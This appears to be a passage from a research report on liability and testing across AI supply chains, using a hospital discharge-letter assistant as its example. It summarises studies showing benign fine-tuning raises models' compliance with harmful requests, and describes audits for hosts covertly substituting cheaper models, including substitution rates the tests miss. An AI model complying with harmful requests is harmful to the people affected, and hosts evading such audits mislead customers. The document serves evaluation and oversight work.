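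The rule can also affect whether anyone runs a test. Suppose wrong letters cause €90,000 of harm a year, which the three companies would share equally. A yearly test of the finished product would cost €45,000 and prevent two-thirds of the harm. It would save €60,000 in total but only €20,000 per company, so no company would pay for it alone. All three would gain if they split the cost and paid €15,000 each.

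If the vendor has no money for damages, however, it has little reason to contribute to the test. If each party is liable only for its own share, the test saves the other two only €40,000, which is less than it costs, so they skip it. Joint liability makes them cover the vendor's share too, which raises their saving to €60,000. That is more than the test costs, so they have reason to pay for it.

This calculation assumes that the companies can find one another and strike a deal. A vendor and a hospital already have a contract, so they probably can. But a developer whose model is used in hundreds of products can't negotiate a test with every hospital, and any company may hold out, hoping the others will pay.

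### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies this rule to software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, so an assistant already on sale mostly stays under the older law. National parliaments also have to write the directive into their own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* gives December 9 as the deadline for all 27 member states, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found in June that many had made little progress. Patients in states that miss the deadline may have to wait, because a person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company.

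Under the Directive, the vendor of the discharge assistant is its manufacturer and is liable for injuries caused by any defect in the product, including one in a component the vendor chose to build in. The developer is liable alongside the vendor if its model was a defective component that made the product defective. If either company is outside the EU, its importer or representative inside the EU is liable too. The hospital is usually a user, whose liability depends on national law, but it becomes a manufacturer if it builds its own tool or substantially modifies one outside the maker's control.

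Several provisions deal with excuses that are common in long supply chains:

- **"The doctor should have caught it."** Another party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person.
- **"Our terms disclaim liability."** A contract cannot limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, although companies can still use contracts to divide the cost among themselves.
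- **"It worked when we sold it."** This is no defense if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of a necessary one, within the manufacturer's control.
- **"Something else in the system caused it."** In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it.

A component maker has one defense that fits the logic of assumptions and guarantees. The developer escapes liability if the defect is due to the vendor's product design or its instructions to the developer. A written list of assumptions would be useful evidence. If the developer had warned that its model was unreliable on scanned lists and the vendor connected it to them anyway, the developer would have a good case. Without such a warning, the two companies would probably argue about what the vendor should have known.

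The Directive is gentler on small software companies, because it lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to recover its costs from them if their software turns out to be defective. Such an agreement may help start-ups win customers, but it also weakens their reason to test.

### Does liability come too late?

Liability applies only after somebody is hurt, and then somebody has to prove the cause, which can be very hard in AI supply chains. A review on the legal site Jotwell describes Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh's argument that it may be impossible to identify which company, or combination of companies, caused a given output. The reviewer nonetheless lists joint and several liability among the legal models that are still useful.

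Joint liability makes the patient's case against the vendor easier to prove. The patient must show that the assistant was defective and caused the injury, but not whether the invented drug came from the model, the instructions or the link to the records. The Directive reduces the burden of proof further. Once the patient has presented a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that what remains unproved is likely. The vendor can try to rebut either presumption.

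The patient faces the problem of proof again when suing the developer, because the patient must show that the model itself was defective, though the same presumptions help. This difficulty matters most when the vendor is bankrupt, which is also when joint liability is most valuable.

To the objection that liability comes too late, supporters reply that companies respond to the prospect of a claim long before one arrives. The Directive also makes it harder to escape liability by staying ignorant. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A vendor that never looked for invented drugs can't use this defense if a pharmacist with 300 records would have found them.

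The reply is weaker when few victims make a claim. In the earlier example, a test costing €45,000 was worthwhile because it prevented €60,000 of harm. If only one injured patient in five sues, the companies expect to save just €12,000, and the test is no longer worthwhile for them. Letters that name the wrong drug but hurt nobody cost the companies nothing. Liability probably encourages checks on severe, easily traced failures, such as an overdose from an infusion pump, much more than checks on errors that a family doctor quietly corrects.

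### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act assigns tasks before anything goes wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes three main roles in the Act, which also has some rules for suppliers of parts. Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that supplies a model or a system.

| Role under the Act | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The developer | Inform companies that build on the model; for the most capable models, assess and reduce large-scale risks |
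| Provider of a high-risk system | The vendor | Manage risks, reach and declare a suitable level of accuracy, show that the system complies |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The hospital | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs, report incidents |
| Supplier of a model, tool or service for a high-risk system | The developer, the host, or the maker of a drug database | Agree in writing with the system's provider on information, technical access and help |

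Much of this division of duties resembles an assumption and a guarantee. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow those instructions and, as far as it controls the input data, to make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. Under that rule, the hospital would be responsible for a ward with scanned medication lists. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

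But Article 26 does not require the hospital to test the system on its own records before launch. The provider tests the product for many customers, and the deployer monitors it once it is running, so the system's first real test on that hospital's records may come when it is already being used on patients.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* covers companies that put a system to a new use. If a hospital takes a general chatbot and makes it sort emergency patients by urgency, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Since an amendment in July 2026, the original provider has had to give the new provider technical documents, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. This substantially helps buyers who can't otherwise look inside a product. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified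 that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, in which case the hospital would still have all of a provider's duties but no right to this help.

Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or helps protect, a product that already needs safety approval, such as certain medical devices, or because its purpose is on a list that includes emergency triage and access to education. A sepsis alert could well qualify as a medical device. A program that drafts letters for a doctor to review may fall outside both groups, and then neither the vendor nor the hospital would have those duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in all its materials, so an exclusion in the terms of service alone would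 not be enough.

The duties are also late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a purpose on the Act's list, such as emergency triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
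| Those in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A system of a type already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until its provider significantly changes its design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then describe their changes as minor. Boeing's case suggests that regulators shouldn't let companies decide whether their own changes are significant.

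The delay also affects liability. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives injured people no right to sue under it. But under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A breach of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could therefore help a patient win a case. Until those requirements apply, patients will have to rely on other safety laws, such as those on medical devices.

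### Tools that agents use

Suppose the vendor turns its assistant into an agent that looks up each drug in an outside database before writing a letter. The database company then changes how it matches brand names to generic ones, and the letters begin to list the wrong medicines. Gardhouse and colleagues consider tool suppliers like this one perhaps the hardest part of the many-hands problem for AI agents. Tools strongly affect what an agent can do and how it can fail, but their makers are not providers of general-purpose models or AI systems, so they fall outside the Act's main categories.

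The critique is right about the main duties, but the Act does place some requirements on toolmakers. If the vendor's agent is high-risk, the vendor and the database company must have a written agreement on the information and access the vendor needs. The European Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such agreements. The maker of a free, open-source tool doesn't need an agreement. An agent that chooses its tools while working may also pick one whose maker has no contract with anyone in the chain.

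Gardhouse and colleagues would start by pooling the information that companies already have to provide under the Act in one central body, such as the AI Office. This could reveal that fifty products depend on the same database, a pattern no single vendor can see. But someone would have to study all that information. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, and its work goes well beyond enforcement. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people just to implement the Act.

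### Allocating duties by contribution, knowledge and control

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, published in July 2026, proposes a more flexible approach. Regulators would allocate responsibility according to how much each company contributes to a risk, knows about it, controls it and can prevent it. The organization using the AI would keep the primary responsibility, but companies upstream would share in it where they shaped the risk. Microsoft, which hosts and sells AI models, funded the research and could benefit from a proposal that leaves the main responsibility with the customer, although regulators already tend to put it there.

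The criteria give a clear answer when they all point to the same company. If the vendor rewrites its instructions and the letters get worse, the vendor made the change, knew about it, controlled it and could have tested it. With the scanned lists, the criteria point to both the hospital and the vendor. The hospital knows which ward has scans, the vendor knows that scans are a problem, and either could have prevented the failure if it had known what the other knew. A regulator or a contract would still have to turn the criteria into tasks, for example by requiring the vendor to publish its conditions and the hospital to confirm each one in writing before launch.

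Hospitals are unlikely to negotiate such terms with a large model developer. The paper cites a British regime for critical third parties, which brings some suppliers under direct supervision. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with severe scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. The paper predicts that all the major model developers will become candidates for designation once the financial sector depends on their models.

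It also identifies difficulties. Foreign governments may object when British regulators supervise their companies, and a supplier could face overlapping or contradictory demands from many countries. Regulators may also lack the expertise to combine what they learn from suppliers and users. A more basic limit for hospitals is that the regime protects the financial system, which a model that gets drug names wrong does not threaten.

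## Does a test of the model show how the product will behave?

The case for making the developer verify depends on whether its test results still hold for the products built on its model.

Several things can change a model's behavior between the developer's test and the hospital ward. A company may train the model further. A host runs it with its own software and settings, other companies add instructions, and the vendor connects it to records and tools. Researchers have measured the effects of further training and hosting in some detail, but they know much less about what happens when all the parts work together.

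### Further training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on examples of their own task. For instance, a vendor might use past discharge letters to teach the model the hospital's style. Nothing in those letters would teach it to misbehave, so one might expect the developer's safety results to still hold.

A test of the model often doesn't show how the product will behave. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. They sent each model three standard sets of harmful requests before and after the training, and had another model count the harmful answers. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers by 7.7 percentage points on average.

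The effect varied a great deal between models. These are the results for the film reviews, averaged over the three sets of requests:

| Model | Harmful answers before training | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 23% | 27% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 51% |

A vendor comparing the original models would have ranked Qwen3-1.7B second, but after this training it was the worst of the five. GLM-4-9B stayed clearly ahead. The order changed less with the other tasks, and a few models gave fewer harmful answers after training. Five models are weak evidence, but a small lead in a developer's test seems to mean very little once a vendor has fine-tuned the model.

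The language of the test matters too. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on the same 1,000 harmless questions and answers in nine languages. They compared 357 models, including the originals and repeated runs. They sent each one the same 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of its training.

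Google's Gemma-3-4B hardly changed on the English requests after training in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had. The smallest Qwen model became less compliant with harmful requests in almost every language. The training may have damaged it, since it also complied less with harmless requests. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably predict these changes. As harmful compliance rose, the scores rose in some models and fell in others.

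This matters for a hospital like Groningen's, where the letters are in Dutch. A vendor that fine-tuned a model on Dutch letters and then repeated only the developer's English safety test could easily miss a change. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a multilingual model on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic checker then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, with no detectable change in English. The Korean figure rose by about as much when they left out the Korean examples, so testing only the languages used in fine-tuning may not be enough either.

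### How much of the change is real

Nikkumbh and colleagues also asked three native speakers from outside the team to read the Korean answers, without telling them which version of the model had written each one. All three found a rise, but only 40% to 75% as large as the one the checker had measured. The checker had also begun to flag more of the model's answers to harmless questions, so it was probably reacting in part to a new style of writing.

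A more basic problem is that the conclusion about whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe can change with the benchmark and with the automatic judge. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada found this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), after fine-tuning four models on five datasets and testing them with 1,840 harmful questions from several benchmarks. They compared two judges, one that checks for harmful content and one that checks for compliance.

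In one case, a model trained on multiple-choice science questions began to answer harmful questions with single letters too. The judge of harmful content marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and the judge counted this as a loss of safety. By the end of training, the two largest models gave about as many harmful answers as at the start, and only the smallest gave more on average.

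Even punctuation can produce a false alarm. For *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small models for healthcare, law and finance. The scoring program searched for refusal phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so when Llama 3.2 wrote a curly one, the program counted the refusal as compliance. This inflated the model's rate of harmful compliance several times over and made its safety seem to collapse. In the corrected results, harmful compliance rose after fine-tuning by about three points on average in the models that already had safety training. The largest rise was ten points, for Gemma-2 on healthcare.

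Paramkusham also measured truthfulness with a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Gemma-2 lost about six points on these questions after healthcare or finance training, while Llama 3.2 gained about two after legal or finance training. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which fine-tuning raised scores on medical exam questions but truthfulness scores fell under every standard way of choosing the training data.

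A vendor cannot assume that a model trained for medicine will be safer in a hospital. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. Each model received 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as to give one patient the medication labeled for another.

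Most of these experiments fine-tuned a model for the experiment. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested models that other people had adapted and published. Eight relatives of one small Llama model scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. One of the eight was the raw model from before that training, and without it the average drop is about three points. The sample also includes models deliberately made unsafe, so even three points may overstate the effect of ordinary adaptation. Four relatives of a small Qwen model showed no average drop.

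Across these studies, harmless fine-tuning seems to make a model somewhat less safe on average, with large exceptions in both directions. Nearly all the fine-tuned models were small, because small open models are cheap to retrain, and commercial models may well lose less safety. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiments, the larger models generally changed less than the smallest ones. The researchers also mostly counted answers to harmful requests. Their results are a good reason to retest a fine-tuned discharge assistant, but the hospital can't learn from them how often the assistant will invent a drug.

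### Checking what a host is running

A host can change a model's answers without training it. To save memory, the host may store the model's numbers less precisely (quantization). It also chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Customers usually see only the text that comes back.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a way to check a host from the text alone. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model to compare it with, which is easiest to get when the developer has published the model. The test then goes as follows:

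1. **Choose the prompts.** Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. **Collect two sets of answers.** The trusted copy and the host each continue every passage about ten times, with the same settings. Models choose words partly at random, so even two identical services will produce different texts.
3. **Compare the answers in pairs.** For two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character.
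4. **Calculate a distance.** Let *T* be the average number of matches between two of the trusted copy's answers, *H* the average between two of the host's, and *M* the average when one answer comes from each. The distance is *T* + *H* − 2*M*.
5. **Check whether chance could explain it.** The tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the distance again, many times over. If fewer than 1% of these random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the two services probably differ.

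Suppose the trusted copy's answers match each other at 12 positions on average. If the host runs the same model in the same way, *H* and *M* will also be about 12, and the distance will be about 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If the host's answers match each other at 14 positions but match the trusted copy's at only 10, the distance is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. The distance is calculated only from matches between answers, so it doesn't show whether the answers are correct.

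When Gao and colleagues deliberately altered models, their test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time with ten answers per prompt. The test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. This is further evidence that fine-tuning affects a model's behavior beyond the task it was fine-tuned on.

In the summer of 2024, they used the test on 31 services from nine companies. Each service offered one of four Llama models. They failed a service only if it differed both from Meta's full-precision model and from a common version with half the precision. Eleven services failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. One Perplexity service differed from Meta's model about as much as an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All the services from Together AI, which Liang had co-founded, passed.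 The paper discloses the connection and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

These results are more than two years old. A failure meant that the text was different, not necessarily worse, so the results don't rank quality. On programming problems, where Gao and colleagues could check the answers, larger distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy, but only loosely. A hospital could use the test to detect a change at the host, but not to find out whether invented drugs had become more common.

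### Honest settings that look like a different model

Catching a host that has swapped the whole model is fairly easy. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) found that 250 requests were enough to separate honest service from full substitution among 16 models, including models from the same family. Smaller changes are much harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues trained programs to tell a quantized model's text from the original's, but the programs were right about half the time, no better than chance.

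A dishonest host could also send only one request in ten to a cheaper model. An auditor looking for such small deviations will also find innocent ones, because honest hosts use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them. If the auditor treats every difference as fraud, they will accuse honest companies, but a threshold high enough to allow for every honest setting might miss real substitution.

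*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) measured how serious this problem is. It adjusted two older tests, one by Gao and colleagues and one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), to tolerate a range of honest settings. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a host that sent 10% of them to a cheaper model.

A new temperature makes all the answers a little more or less predictable, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that look odd at any temperature. The company's own test therefore corrects for the overall shift and then counts the odd answers that remain. It raised a false alarm in at most 7% of audits on each of 26 honest services. In 13 of 16 trials with different substitutes and settings, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. But in one trial, where the substitute was the previous version of the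 same model, it never detected the substitution.

Cai and colleagues think auditors could do better if they had more than the model's text. A host could reveal the probability the model assigned to each word, or use hardware that can prove which model it has loaded. Either would require the host's cooperation.

All of this work is mainly about fraud, but a hospital also needs to know about honest changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) deliberately excludes changes to temperature, which controls randomness, and to how much a model reasons before answering, because a host that bills by the amount of text makes no extra profit from them. That is sensible for a customer who suspects overcharging, but Groningen's researchers tested their summaries with the temperature set to zero. If someone raised it later, the hospital would still be getting the model it paid for, but its test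 results would no longer apply to the letters.

### How a host's software broke Kimi K2

Hosting can cause a much larger failure with no change to the model. Kimi K2 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is good at calling tools. A tool call is a structured request to another program, for example to look up a drug in a database. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running Kimi K2 on vLLM, widely used open-source software for hosting models. The engineer used Moonshot's public test for hosts, which sends 4,000 requests. The model made about 1,300 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM.

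The engineer found three faults:

- **A missing marker.** vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its answer, so the model often carried on with the user's text instead. For security, vLLM passed along only those settings that a model's files openly declared, and Kimi K2's files did not declare this one.
- **Stray code in the prompt.** vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure. Kimi K2's template, which turns a conversation into text for the model, did not expect this and pasted the structure into the prompt as if someone had typed it.
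- **A parser that was too strict.** vLLM threw away tool calls whose labels departed slightly from the official format. The model sometimes wrote such labels because it was copying them from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own service corrects old labels before the model sees them.

After Moonshot corrected the model's files, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000, but more than 300 calls were still invalid. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that were not included in the request. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this, but vLLM did not have one at the time.

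Moonshot's results for its own service were accurate, but they measured the model and Moonshot's software together. vLLM's security rule was also reasonable, and it caused trouble only with a model whose files relied on an undeclared setting. The assumption of use here was that a host would format every conversation the way Moonshot did. If the discharge assistant had to look up each drug through a tool call, most lookups on the faulty setup would have failed, and testing on Moonshot's service would not have revealed the problem.

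### Instructions in different places

Companies give a model background instructions, known as the system prompt, and models give these priority over what the user types. *Position is Power* tested whether it matters where information appears. The researchers told six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google something about the reader, for instance that the reader was a socialist, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They then asked for descriptions of 50 groups of people and used a program to score how negative each description was.

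In five of the six models, the tone varied more from reader to reader when the information about the reader was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. When the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who help preserve inequality. Its description was neutral when the same information was in the user's message. The researchers also asked the models to rank cases by priority in 40 scenarios. In an organ transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients when the information about the reader moved between the system prompt and the user's message.

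The experiment moved a single statement about the reader. It did not combine instructions from several real companies, and its models date from 2024, so we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect in a current product. But it shows that reviewing the wording of instructions isn't enough. If a vendor moves the sentence "The reader is a family doctor" from the message to the system prompt, the generated letters may change even though the wording of the instructions hasn't. The vendor can test for this only with the complete set of instructions in their final positions.

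### Tools, memory and retrieval

The hardest changes to test for arise when one component alters what the next one does. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls this a cascade and gives the hypothetical example of a company chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee who is having a bad day writes that work feels overwhelming. The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined messages as a crisis. The classification triggers a crisis plan, a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about the employee.

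A test of the language model would find nothing wrong, because the model replied sensibly to the situation that the other components described. Neumann and Singh argue that a test of the whole chatbot might miss the problem too, if none of the test messages triggered the crisis plan. And if the testers noticed the report, they might not be able to tell which component had caused it. With AI agents that choose their own tools, a chain may include a new tool the day after it passes its test.

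Neumann and Singh give examples but no measurements, so their paper can't show how common harmful cascades are. The Kimi K2 case is one real example. A badly formatted label from another system entered the conversation, the model imitated it, and vLLM then discarded an otherwise valid tool call.

Something similar could happen to the discharge assistant. Suppose the vendor adds a memory that learns how each doctor writes, and one doctor likes to write "continue the usual blood thinner". The memory and the vendor's drug-name filter each pass their own tests, and the drafts sound like the doctor. But once both are running, the assistant may use the doctor's phrase for a patient who takes no blood thinner. The filter lets the phrase through because it contains no drug name.

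A pharmacist comparing the letters with the records could catch this error without knowing that the memory exists. To fix the letters, however, somebody has to know about both components and be able to change one of them. The argument about cascades is therefore stronger for repairs than for detection, at least when a fault is visible in the output.

### What the hospital can reuse and what it must retest

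Earlier results keep some of their value after a change, but how much depends on what changed.

| Change | Earlier evidence that is still useful | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor fine-tunes the model on Dutch letters | Large differences between candidate models | The drug rule and other safety rules, in Dutch |
| The host changes its software or settings | The developer's tests, as a guide to what the model can do | A sample of letters, and every kind of tool call |
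| The host replaces the model | Tests of the filter | Every rule for the letters |
| The vendor or hospital changes or moves instructions | Tests of the model's general ability | Every rule, with the complete instructions |
| The vendor adds a memory or a tool | Tests of each component, for tracing faults | The whole product, including repeated use by the same doctor |

The filter is the most reusable part, since it works the same way whichever model wrote the letter and whatever instructions the model had. A vendor that wants its test results to stay valid should put as many rules as it can into ordinary software like this. Rules that need judgment, such as a rule against leaving out something important, will still depend on the model.

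For the rest, a developer's test is more useful for ruling out a model than for approving a product. If a model often lists drugs that aren't in a complete, typed record, the hospital has good reason to look for another model. Even if it never does so in the developer's test, the hospital still has to try it with the vendor's instructions and the ward's scanned lists.

The size of a change seems to be a poor guide to the size of its effect. The fault that did most to stop Kimi K2 from calling tools was one missing marker, and a change meant for sorting film reviews affected how a model handled harmful requests, which have no obvious connection to that task. The hospital should therefore decide whether to retest after a small change based on the cost of the retest, which is low for the drug rule.

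### What measurement would settle the question

None of these experiments followed one rule from a developer's model to a product in daily use. A study that did so could take 50 products built on a handful of models and test the same rule at every stage: on the model alone, after any fine-tuning, on the host's service, with the full instructions, and with real records. The most useful result would be the share of products that fail the last test even though their model passed the first. If that share were one in fifty, it would be reasonable to rely on the developer for that rule, but if it were one in five, every product would need its own test. This share could easily differ between rules, so the study would have to cover several.

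A single hospital could run a smaller experiment to find out whether changes interact. Suppose the vendor has new instructions and the host has a new model. The hospital writes letters from the same 300 records with each of the four combinations and counts the letters that break any of its rules:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 1% | 2% |
| **New model** | 2% | 9% |

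Each change alone adds one percentage point to the failure rate, so the two together would give 3% if their effects simply added up. In this invented example the rate is 9%. The other six points come from the combination, and neither the vendor nor the host could have found them by testing only its own change.

With 300 letters per combination, a gap of six points is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a gap of one point would take more than 25,000 letters in all. The hospital could therefore find a serious interaction but not a slight one. It would also need the old model and the old instructions, and the vendor and the host decide whether those stay available.

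## Can each organization see enough to do its checks?

The hospital can run that comparison only if somebody tells it that the vendor has rewritten the instructions and the host has replaced the model. Often nobody has a duty to tell it, and the hospital may not know which companies to ask.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and it may know whom those companies deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may not know who is involved or what data passes between them. One of their examples is a home thermostat that uses data from a national weather service, which gets its readings from thermometers that belong to others. The homeowner knows who made the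 thermostat but probably doesn't know who looks after the thermometers.

To do its checks, an organization also needs to see more than the names of the companies involved. Groningen's researchers could name every company behind their discharge summaries, but they couldn't read Epic's instructions, and Epic couldn't read the summaries.

The chain can also change from one request to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe software that spots a face in a video and sends it to a separate service to identify the person. That identification may trigger a third system that raises an alert. Nobody can list everyone involved until the video has been processed.

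Cobbe and colleagues say this makes risk management "difficult if not impossible". An assessor needs to know both how a model was made, which the developer knows, and what people will use it for, which the developer's customers know. Often nobody knows or controls enough of both to assess the risks reliably.

This conclusion seems too strong for a rule that is already written down. A pharmacist can compare drug names with a record without seeing any further up the chain, but may not know which letters to check. Suppose the assistant never fails on typed medication lists but invents a drug in 5% of letters from the one ward that uses scanned lists. That ward has 8% of the patients. A random sample of 300 letters from the whole hospital would have about a 30% chance of containing no failures. If the vendor had warned the hospital about scans, the pharmacist could have tested 60 letters from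 that ward, with less than a 5% chance of missing the problem.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a risk can arise from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, so sometimes no supplier has a warning to give.

The horizon is a bigger obstacle after a failure. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a company may learn of an upstream problem only when its own product behaves oddly, and may then struggle to work out where the problem began, why, and what to do about it. If the pharmacist finds no wrong letters in May's sample and six in June's, the developer, the host, the vendor or the hospital's own IT department may have changed something in between. If all four keep a dated list of changes and only the host's has an entry for June, the pharmacist knows to call the host first. Without the lists, the pharmacist has to ask all four, and each can truthfully reply that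 it knows of no fault.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who bears the harms of AI supply chains, finds few standards for keeping such records across a chain. That makes it hard to trace a failure or find who can repair it, and each participant can plausibly blame another. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the records may not exist at all, because a company that doesn't know who might ask it for an explanation also doesn't know what to write down.

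They suggest several ways to see further. Companies could track how data moves between them. AI services could ask new customers what they intend to do, as banks are required to do. The EU's highest court has confirmed that people have a right to know who received their personal data, which could reveal part of a chain. But a company that doesn't know the recipients' names may list only categories of recipients, and asking customers about their plans reveals only one or two more steps in the chain.

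### How people in the chain see their own part

Cobbe and colleagues base their argument on how these chains work and don't measure what anyone in them knows. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI practitioners from around the world, including data labelers, academic researchers, and people who build models or finished products. They asked which ethical issues the interviewees thought they were able to address and responsible for addressing.

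Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, traces many of the answers to modularity, the practice of building software from standard parts. A programmer who uses somebody else's component learns its inputs and outputs but not how it works inside. Modularity makes large systems possible because no single person has to understand everything, but it also makes it hard to find out whether a dataset is biased or how customers will use the product. People who couldn't know these things found it harder to feel responsible for them. Cen and colleagues summarize the result as people taking responsibility only for the components they directly control, and potentially ignoring harms elsewhere in the chain.

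For example, a vendor engineer who maintains the link to the hospital's records could sincerely think that whoever trained the model is responsible for any drugs the discharge assistant invents, while the developer's staff, who have never heard of the assistant, could just as sincerely think the vendor is responsible.

Widder and Nafus found other influences that made it easier to disown a problem, including the rush to grow and the ranking of ethics below the "real work" of building. But their interviewees also described opportunities to act, which came from the company's wish to serve its customers, marketing, friendships, kinship, and quiet resistance at work. Several of these are ordinary ways to hear from people elsewhere in the chain. For example, an engineer whose sister is a family doctor may learn more about discharge letters from her than from the product's documentation.

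Twenty-seven interviews can show how people come to see harms as somebody else's concern, but not how common this is. It is also unclear whether people feel less responsible because they can't see the rest of the chain, or avoid looking because they don't want the responsibility. More information would help in the first case, but in the second, people would need a duty to use it.

Widder and Nafus suggest dividing the ethical work more clearly, or improving the interfaces between components so that this kind of information can pass between them. They also raise the possibility of solving problems without modular supply chains. For a hospital that buys its software, the first two options are much more realistic.

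### What companies publish about agents

Two indexes measure how much AI companies disclose to the public. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that were general-purpose, open to the public and usable without programming. Twelve are chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code. Five operate a browser or computer, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

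The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and correspondence with the developers, and ran no tests of their own. Seven of them split the fields, each filling in the same ones for every agent, and a second person reviewed every entry. Of 240 fields related to safety, 135 (56%) had no public information.

Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but only four have their own published safety evaluations. For most of the others, an outsider can at best read the developer's tests of the underlying model, and those results may not hold once somebody has added instructions, memory and tools.

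An empty field means that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public, not that nobody had run a test. They had a separate label for confirmed absence. The index describes agents as they were on December 31, 2025. It leaves out products built for a single domain, so the discharge assistant wouldn't have qualified.

### Did developers become more secretive?

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies that develop large models on 100 indicators of openness. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition.

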